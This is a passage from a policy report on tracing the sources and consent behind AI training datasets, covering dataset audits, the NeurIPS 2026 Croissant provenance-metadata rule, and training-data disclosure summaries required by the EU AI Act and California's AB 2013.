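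The use of an ordinary YouTube video can concern at least three people or organisations. The uploader may choose a permissive licence, but YouTube forbids outsiders to crawl the site regardless, and a passer-by in the background may not know that the video exists. The group's audits can establish the uploader's licence and YouTube's terms from documents. To check whether the passer-by agreed, an auditor would need a record of what they were asked, which usually doesn't exist.

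A licence doesn't show whether anyone consented, even when it is passed on intact, as DukeMTMC's was in the derivatives that Peng and colleagues could check. Abuse in the files wouldn't affect an audit of sources and licences, so LAION-5B, which named its source and published its terms, would probably have done well. The group has come closest to inspecting content in *Consent in Crisis*, where annotators recorded whether explicit, illicit or hateful material was clearly present on a website. They saw some on 1.1% of the largest sites and 0.6% of a random sample. That could justify a closer look at a site, but it doesn't identify particular images, and a site where annotators saw no such material could still host abusive images.

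A dataset can also carry a licence that nobody had the right to grant. Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT label. An auditor could discover the problem because the pirate library was a known source, but could not have made the same check on NudeNet, whose public documentation named no sites.

### The cost of keeping up

Hugging Face grew to more than 900,000 datasets between March 2023 and August 2026, adding an average of about 700 a day. At that rate, it adds more datasets in three days than the 1,858 covered by the first audit, and more in six days than the 3,916 covered by the larger one.

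Tracing one dataset might take an hour, though this is a guess and probably too low for a merged collection. At that rate, and at the $25–30 an hour that Longpre and colleagues paid their website annotators, tracing 900,000 datasets once would cost between $22.5 million and $27 million. Keeping up with new ones would take nearly 90 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. This is too much work for volunteers, but the industry could pay for it. The higher figure is less than 2% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books.

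Jewitt and colleagues found that 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links from unlicensed datasets to licensed models. Auditors could therefore correct most of the licence problems without tracing every dataset, by starting with the most widely used ones. This approach suits licences better than abuse images, for which a dataset's popularity matters less.

AI agents should greatly reduce the work of reading, but they depend on the same documents as human auditors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover a source that a dataset's makers left out or concealed. The person who runs the scraper can record the site, the date and the terms in a few minutes, but an auditor five years later may search for days and find nothing.

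## The NeurIPS 2026 rule on machine-readable source records

In 2026 NeurIPS began requiring authors who submit new datasets to one of its tracks to include a machine-readable record of where the data came from. A conference can make dataset builders do this because they want their papers accepted.

### From encouragement to a requirement

NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, and at first only encouraged authors to document their data with a template such as a datasheet. In 2024 the organisers also encouraged them to submit a Croissant file, which describes a dataset in a standard machine-readable format. *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025) reports that many authors found this burdensome because the tools were new. By 2025 the main hosting sites could generate most of the file automatically, and the organisers made submitting one compulsory.

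In 2025, NeurIPS did not yet require the Responsible AI (RAI) fields, which cover matters such as bias, sensitive content and origin. In its report on that round, it calls adoption of these fields "minimal". Authors filled in the compulsory fields much more often. The licence was missing from 11.9% of initial submissions, and the dataset's name from fewer than 1%.

For 2026, the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and also made a minimal set of RAI fields compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that standard information about a dataset's creation, limits and intended use reduces the risk of misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. These benefits go mostly to researchers who use the data. The announcement doesn't mention the consent of the people in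 the data, which helps explain what the fields leave out.

### What a Croissant file contains

A Croissant file is a text file of labelled entries that accompanies a dataset. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains the format. Its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) illustrates the format with PASS, a large image dataset whose makers left out pictures of people. The PASS file starts with the dataset's name, description, licence and web address. It then lists the downloads, which are a table and an archive of pictures. Finally, it describes each record's contents: an image, the date it was taken, and a hash that identifies it in the larger collection it came from. A program can use these entries to load the dataset without anyone reading instructions.

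These basic entries, which NeurIPS calls the core fields, contain little information about where the data came from. The field labeled "source" identifies the file or column a program should read, not the website the data came from. The metadata file can also include a cryptographic hash of each download. If the download is an archive of 10,000 pictures, the hash covers the whole archive, so nobody can use it to check individual pictures against a list of known abuse images.

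MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata. Most of that growth probably comes from hosting sites that generate the core fields automatically. Software can determine a file's type and size by opening it, but not where a team found its pictures.

### The eight minimal fields

In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists eight fields that authors have to add:

| Field | What authors describe |
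|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | What the dataset is unsuitable for |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Groups or situations that it over- or under-represents |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Personal details such as age, health or religion |
| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the dataset measures, and the evidence that it does so |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse |
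| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | Whether any of the data is synthetic (yes or no) |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | The datasets from which the team made this one |
| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How the team collected, processed and labelled the data, and who or what did the work |

The last two fields come from PROV-O, a web standard that describes an item's history as a series of activities by agents, who may be people or programs. According to MLCommons, Croissant 1.1 can attach such a history to a dataset, a file or a single record. NeurIPS requires it only for the dataset as a whole.

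Authors fill in `prov:wasDerivedFrom` with the web address of each parent dataset. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, also has space for the parent's name, publisher and licence, and includes a warning that a parent's restrictions carry over to anything made from it. With such an entry, users of MS1MV2 could have followed the address to MS-Celeb-1M and its non-commercial licence.

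Under `prov:wasGeneratedBy`, authors give the period and geographic scope of collection, and any instruments or protocols. For preprocessing, they describe how they cleaned and filtered the data. For annotation, they describe the labels, the instructions to labellers and the quality checks. The online form also includes questions about the people involved, such as their affiliations and location, and about how the team screened and paid any crowdworkers. An honest entry would show who labelled the images, which the papers on nudity detection often left unclear.

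### The origin fields for a scraped dataset

Suppose a team scrapes 50,000 photographs of people to train a program that recognises hairstyles. (The dataset is invented.) The team could complete the origin fields briefly or in detail:

| Part of the record | Brief entry | Detailed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Parent datasets | None | None |
| Collection | "We collected images from the internet in February 2026 with an automated script." | "Between 2 and 20 February 2026 our script collected 31,000 images from a photo-sharing site, 12,000 from hairdressers' public pages on a social network and 7,000 from an anonymous image board. We did not contact the people shown." (With the real name of each site.) |
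| Preprocessing | "We removed unsuitable images." | "We removed exact duplicates, images without a detectable face and files under 256 pixels wide. We did not compare the images with lists of known abuse material." |
| Annotation | "Annotators labelled the images." | "Twelve paid workers, hired through an online marketplace, each chose one of 40 hairstyles per image. They saw the whole photograph." |

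The first row is the same in both columns because the team started from websites, which aren't datasets. A new scrape therefore has no parent dataset to name, and its sources appear only if the team describes them under collection. NeurIPS's list of collection details (period, geographic scope, instruments and protocols) doesn't include the names of websites. The guidelines do ask for the "platforms used to collect" the data. A careful author might take that to include websites, but another could reasonably take it to mean crowdsourcing platforms, which is how the online form uses the word.

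If a second team crops the faces and releases them as a new dataset, it has to name the first dataset as its parent. A reader who follows that link will learn that 7,000 pictures came from an anonymous board if the first team wrote the detailed entry, but only that they came from "the internet" if it wrote the brief one. The parent field will probably make derivative datasets much easier to trace, but readers will still learn only what the original collectors reported about their sources.

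Some scrapes fall between the two cases. A team that filters Common Crawl, as LAION did, can name that archive as the parent, and Common Crawl has adopted Croissant 1.1. The entry would be correct, but the archive covers an enormous number of websites, so an auditor would still need the address of each image.

### Where consent comes in

None of the eight fields is specifically about consent. The closest is the one for personal and sensitive information. The categories NeurIPS suggests for it include gender, age, health and religion, but not nudity, sexual behaviour or recognisable faces. Authors using the online form are also asked for "the legal and ethical basis" for including sensitive information. Some will discuss consent there, but others will write that the photographs were public, which is why the University of Washington saw no need to review LAION-5B.

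Croissant 1.1 supports standard tags for permitted uses, such as "General Research Use", so that software can find the limits of people's consent, but NeurIPS doesn't require them. The tags would also be easy to misuse, because a team could mark its scraped photographs for general research without having asked anyone.

The conference raises consent in its paper checklist, a separate list of questions that authors answer in the paper. The Croissant file is meant to accompany the data, but the checklist answers stay with the paper, so someone who downloads only the dataset won't see them. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. It also tells them to request an ethics review if they aren't sure that a dataset was collected with respect for privacy and consent. This is probably the conference's best safeguard for people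 in scraped pictures, but it depends on a reviewer noticing the problem.

### How NeurIPS checks the files

Authors first run the file through an online validator. NeurIPS lists four checks: that the file is valid JSON (a text format), that it follows the Croissant format, that it includes the required RAI fields, and that a program can load records in a reasonable time. After the 2026 deadline, the organisers checked submissions for compliance and desk-rejected, without a full review, those that clearly failed to provide a valid file.

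Reviewers then receive an automated report on each remaining dataset and add their own judgement. Authors can fix minor problems during the review. Reviewers should report serious gaps to the area chair, who oversees the paper. Empty or placeholder text can still lead to desk rejection.

In these instructions, the compulsory check of RAI metadata mentions biases, limits, intended use and sensitive information, and a longer passage adds social impact. Neither mentions parent datasets or how the team collected the data, so a reviewer who followed the instructions exactly could approve the brief entries for the hairstyle dataset.

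NeurIPS doesn't state how many submissions it desk-rejected, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published compliance figures for the round. Figures may follow, since its report on the 2025 round came out in December of that year. However, a count of files with all eight fields would not distinguish the better version of the hairstyle entry from the worse one.

The rule also applies to a small share of datasets. It covers one track, and NeurIPS (2026) exempts submissions that introduce no new data, so a paper that only tests a method on MS1MV2 or counts exposed body parts with NudeNet doesn't need a file. The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, and 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. At the same rate, about 1,700 of the submissions would have done so. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face that year, so if each paper introduced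 one dataset, the rule would cover fewer than one for every 200 created there.

An accepted paper's datasets must be public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. This conflicts with McDonald and colleagues' advice not to redistribute nude images. NeurIPS allows restricted access when the public good requires it, for example with sensitive medical data, but the application procedure has to be quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed for many years. The data trust that Cintaqia and colleagues propose might not qualify if its board took months over each application. An explicit exception for intimate images would be sensible.

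### What dataset papers already report

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of this information authors normally provide. It examined 602 papers that introduce datasets and recorded which of 30 Croissant fields (10 core and 20 RAI) a reader could fill in from the paper alone. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made a first attempt at every paper. Twenty-two volunteers then checked its answers for 102 of the papers, with at least three people rating each one, but nobody checked the other 500.

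On average, the papers documented 64.0% of the fields. In the human-checked group, 35.6% of the RAI entries were empty, compared with 11.9% of the core entries. The rates for individual fields varied widely:

| Information in the paper | Human-checked (102 papers) | Machine-labelled (500 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| How the team collected the data | 100% | 99% |
| Description of the raw source data | 100% | 99% |
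| When the team collected it | 26% | 21% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |

The first two rows seem to conflict with the review of nudity-detection papers, where about a fifth of the teams that built a dataset named no source. This is probably because Arda and colleagues counted any description. A paper that reported "images scraped from the web" would probably count as documenting both its collection method and its raw data. The collection period is harder to report vaguely, and only about 22% of all the papers gave one.

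Some of the low figures are less worrying than they look. Many authors put the licence on the hosting page, which the study did not cover. A paper about mathematics problems may not mention sensitive information because its dataset contains none.

The 30 fields don't include consent or either of the two `prov:` fields, so the study can't show how well authors will handle the new origin fields. But it shows that the Croissant vocabulary already had a separate field for raw source data. NeurIPS left that field out of its minimal set, although it comes closer than any of the eight fields in that set to recording which websites a team used.

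The results probably make dataset papers look better than they generally are. Arda and colleagues chose mainly from the most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, and Yang and colleagues had already found that popular datasets there have much fuller cards. Every dataset in the study also has a paper, which many uploads lack. Arda and colleagues cite a less favourable result. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) found that only 40% of the dataset papers it reviewed addressed ethical concerns.

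### Whether software can fill in the fields

Arda and colleagues also tested 24 systems that extract Croissant metadata from papers. The best, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1 and cost about 13 cents per paper. It scored 0.94 on collection methods but only 0.53 on personal and sensitive information.

Newer models will probably do better, but they can't extract a website's name from a paper that doesn't give it. The systems also tended to fill in fields that the papers hadn't documented, which is particularly bad in a source record because an auditor who relies on an invented collection period will look up the wrong terms of service. Arda and colleagues therefore recommend that software produce a draft for the authors to correct. This should work well at submission, when the authors can still add what they left out, but it works much less well for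 a ten-year-old dataset whose makers have moved on to other work.

Drafts would also reduce the work for authors, though that work already seems manageable for most of them. Of 851 authors surveyed about the 2025 round, 82% reported a smooth experience with hosting and 16% had difficulties, often with files of a terabyte or more or with sites that became unstable near the deadline. Those authors didn't have to complete the RAI fields, which require written answers. A team that knows its data could probably write all eight entries in an afternoon. Merged datasets are harder. The online form has space for five parent datasets, so a team that combined 40 would have to edit the file by hand.

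NeurIPS lets authors refer to a section of the paper when information, such as an equation, doesn't fit the format. If authors use this as a general shortcut, their files will contain little more than "see Appendix C", and a program that searches thousands of such files for a particular website will find nothing.

### Records attached to single images

A record for the whole dataset doesn't show which of the 50,000 hairstyle photographs came from the anonymous board. In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues (2026) propose storing each picture's history inside the image file, in the same text format that Croissant uses. In their example, the record for a generated picture of two dogs in a park includes the creator, the date, the image model and the prompt. For a scraped photograph, the record could include the web page and the download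 date.

Embedding an image's history in its file would help prevent the loss of records that occurred as teams copied and cropped MS-Celeb-1M, because the history would stay with the image when someone moved it to another folder. But many programs discard embedded information when they resize or re-save an image, and dataset makers routinely do both, so Vonderhaar and colleagues overstate the method's benefit when they claim it prevents data loss. They entered their example by hand, expect difficulties with hundreds of thousands of images, and have left protection against tampering for later work.

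Embedding the source address in the image file has two further drawbacks for pictures of people. Adding text to a file changes its cryptographic hash, so an exact comparison with a list of known abuse images would fail unless the team had hashed the original first. Also, if a woman's photograph contains the address of her page, anyone who receives the picture can find her. A separate table, open only to vetted auditors, avoids both problems. PASS already has a table with an entry for each image.

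### Whether a completed field is true

The validator can't check whether an entry is accurate, and reviewers can't check this much better. In the survey of the 2025 round, 11% of the 155 reviewers who replied hadn't inspected the data at all. Even a reviewer who looked at photographs of hairstyles couldn't tell from them which sites they came from.

Some statements are easier to test than others. If a team names a parent dataset, anyone with both sets of files can compare them. If it names a website, a checker needs the addresses of individual pictures. NeurIPS could ask randomly selected teams to supply, in confidence, the addresses of 20 images each, and check whether they match the description. This would take little time per dataset, and the chance of being checked would discourage authors from inventing sources. A claim that everyone consented is harder to test because the checker would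 need to see the consent forms.

Even without such checks, a specific false statement is more useful than a vague true one. If a team names only a photo-sharing site and an auditor later traces the team's pictures to an anonymous board, the conference has good grounds to retract the paper. It would be much harder to penalise a team that truthfully wrote "the internet".

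## Disclosure laws in the European Union and California

The NeurIPS rule applies only to papers submitted to the conference. Companies that sell the leading AI models often publish no paper about their data, so reviewers have nothing to question. OpenAI described the exact mix of data behind GPT-3, but Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the company released nothing similar for GPT-4. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

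### How little companies had published

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the makers of large AI models on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, and companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall comes from changes in the scoring. According to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team made the criteria for several questions stricter and scored four companies for the first time. A high score was still possible, since IBM got 95.

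Developers can get data by crawling the web, licensing it or taking it from users, among other ways. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, a score of 0 for disclosing how it gets its data, because the company had provided no information.

### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Makers of free and open-source models have to do this too. They must all use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has different requirements for each source of data:

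- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the rest.
- **Licensed datasets:** only whether the company has any, and whether they contain text, images, video or audio.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if the public already knows about them, and otherwise a general description.
- **Scraped data:** the crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names.
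- **Everything else:** short descriptions of data from users, data generated by AI, and any other sources.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the company used. A company that trained a model on a billion images from public datasets would have to name only the datasets that supplied more than 30 million. It could use all of NudeNet (700,000 images) and MS-Celeb-1M (about 10 million) without naming either.

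For scraped data, a company must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 200,000 domains would list 20,000, while a small company that scraped the same number would list 1,000. But a company that gets its web pages from Common Crawl reports that archive as a public dataset and doesn't have to list any of the sites in it.

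The template also has a field for the steps a company took to keep out illegal content. The instructions mention child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work, but not intimate images of adults.

The Commission limited the required detail partly to protect trade secrets. Companies don't have to reveal how much of their data came from each source, and they give the total size only as one of three ranges. For images, the middle range runs from a million to a billion. Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, criticises these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

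The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular content was in the training data.

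### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers free and paid generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, and it applies again each time a developer substantially modifies one. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected and first used the data. California has no template like the Commission's, and developers don't have to list the websites they scraped.

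California's disclosure law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists two more exemptions, one for systems that only operate aircraft and one for defence or national security systems that only federal bodies can use.

Neither law would have required a summary for NudeNet, because its detector does a single task and doesn't generate anything. A university that releases a dataset without a model also has no duty under either law.

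xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, private property and due process, among other things. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

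xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the appeal was still pending, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from a policy group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year. The judge's refusal left the law in force in the meantime.

### Testing Midjourney's two summaries

Midjourney has published a summary under each law. Suppose a woman's former partner posted intimate pictures of her on an image board in 2023, and she wants to know whether Midjourney trained a model on them. She could look in the company's *AB2013 Documentation* (January 2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content* (March 2026).

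| What she might look for | California document | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | "Publicly accessible repositories" | "A wide variety of data publicly accessible online" |
| Websites | "The public web" | Addresses ending in ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites" |
| Names of crawlers | None | Withheld as confidential |
| Collection period | 2022 to the present | 2023 to the present (crawled data only) |
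| Number of images | Billions, counted together with text and audiovisual content | More than a billion |
| Personal information | Some data may "incidentally" contain it | Filtering to remove sensitive information |
| Child sexual abuse material | Filtering of "certain data with known risk" | The same wording |

She would learn only that Midjourney might have scraped the image board, which she could have guessed. Neither summary names a dataset or website that an auditor could examine, so an outsider can't use either one to find nonconsensual images.

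The EU summary is the more disappointing of the two, because the template has a field that would have helped. The instructions call for full domain names like example.com, but Midjourney gave only the endings, such as .com. On a plain reading, that doesn't answer the question, and even a small company would have had to list up to 1,000 names. Midjourney also withheld the crawlers' names, which the image board's owner would need in order to block a particular crawler.

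Neither document mentions intimate images of adults. Midjourney doesn't state whether it checked its images against lists of known child abuse material, or what it found.

Midjourney's EU summary also reports two figures that look odd together, more than a billion images but less than a billion tokens of text, including captions. A token is a word or part of one, so if every image had a caption, the average caption would be shorter than one token. Many images may have no caption, or Midjourney may have counted captions elsewhere, but readers can't tell from the summary.

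Still, the laws have had some effect. The company that told the Transparency Index nothing about how it gets data now reports using public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, users' data, human annotations and synthetic data. This would be useful to someone studying the industry, but it doesn't help the woman.

### What a list of domains would add

If Midjourney had listed the image board by name, the woman would have a specific reason to write to the company. An auditor could ask a hotline how often people had reported abuse on the board and, if it had a bad record, press Midjourney to check everything it took from it. A category such as "community sites" is too broad for any of this, because it covers both a gardening forum and a board for stolen pictures.

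A domain list would still miss a lot. For the abusive Reddit communities in Cintaqia and colleagues' review, it would show only reddit.com. A small site that specialises in abusive images might fall outside the top 10%. Even a complete list wouldn't show which pictures a company took from a site, so an auditor could use it only to decide where to look.

Outsiders need links to individual images to find specific pictures in a dataset, and such links made the audit of LAION-5B possible. Neither law requires developers to publish them. In California, developers must provide only a high-level summary. The European Commission reasons that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary", which the AI Act's preamble describes as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". Companies may publish individual addresses voluntarily. Public links could also lead people to images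 of abuse, as with LAION-5B, but neither law gives vetted auditors private access to the links instead.

The Commission also recommends that companies answer requests about domains they haven't listed. Compliance is voluntary, and the recommendation refers to works that rights holders put online themselves. It doesn't clearly cover a picture that somebody else posted without the subject's consent. European data-protection law may help the subject more, though she would still have to guess which companies to ask.

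### Summaries from other companies

Midjourney's summary is among the worst, so judging the EU law by it alone would be unfair. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 checks for these summaries. An assessor scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and averages weighted by importance become grades for transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found only five summaries to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

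By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 training-data summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Midjourney got a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+ respectively.

These grades measure how well a company followed the template, not how much an auditor could do with the completed template. Bria AI, an image-generation company, earned an A for usefulness in the January assessment partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires companies to disclose very little about licensed data.

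OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is longer than Midjourney's but has the same main gap. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without identifying the version. In the field for domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as research repositories and "community and general-interest sites". It also states that measures against illegal content "may include" hash matching, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI used it.

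NVIDIA disclosed more about one of its models that process images. It named and linked the large public datasets it used, and reported scanning its image datasets for known child sexual abuse material. One of the named datasets is Open Images, in which Prabhu and Birhane had found photographs of children included without consent. An outsider can therefore connect the model with a known problem, which nobody could do with Midjourney's answer. But NVIDIA left the field for scraped domains blank.

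That field has generally failed. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had stated which websites it crawled. The number of known summaries has doubled since the August deadline, which seems to have led companies to publish something, but not the detail that would help most.

### Trade secrets, security and burden

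xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". There is something to this, since a rival could learn from a detailed list which obscure sites a company had found worth scraping. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* replies that completed EU summaries would reveal no meaningful competitive secrets. That seems right for most of the template, which the Commission wrote with trade secrets in mind, and less certain for the list of domains.

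CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming information it obtained from other people as its own trade secret. The objection is fair for the pictures themselves, though a company's selection of sources could still be valuable. The trade-secret argument applies mainly to publishing the list, and is much weaker against giving it in confidence to a regulator or a child-protection hotline.

Companies also withhold information because of contracts. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* does not name private suppliers because the company's deals with them are confidential. The template allows this for datasets that aren't publicly known, which gives a company that wants to avoid questions about its pictures a reason to buy them from a supplier instead of scraping them.

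Security is a stronger reason to withhold links than to withhold domain names. Exact addresses could help an attacker swap training images, the risk that led LAION to compute its hashes, but a list of large sites would help much less.

The complaint about burden is the least convincing. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded AI companies should be able to do what smaller developers have done. A company that runs its own crawler can count the content from each domain with a simple program if it kept the web addresses. This is harder for older models, but the Commission lets companies declare and justify gaps in what they know about them.

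Rights holders have complained that the EU demands too little. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted major copyright holders who said a draft code of practice under the AI Act offered "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights. They were criticizing the code, not the template, but Midjourney's summary would have done little to reassure them. Publishers want many of the same details as people in scraped pictures, such as the names of sites and crawlers. Publishers can also afford lawyers, so most of the effort to get those details will probably come from them. But a publisher may settle for payment, and the pictures can then stay in the dataset.

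The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, about its brief in the xAI case, argues that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. Without enforcement, both laws leave much of that decision to the companies. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied with the duty to publish summaries. The AI Office could reject an answer like ".com, .org, and .net" under its existing template.
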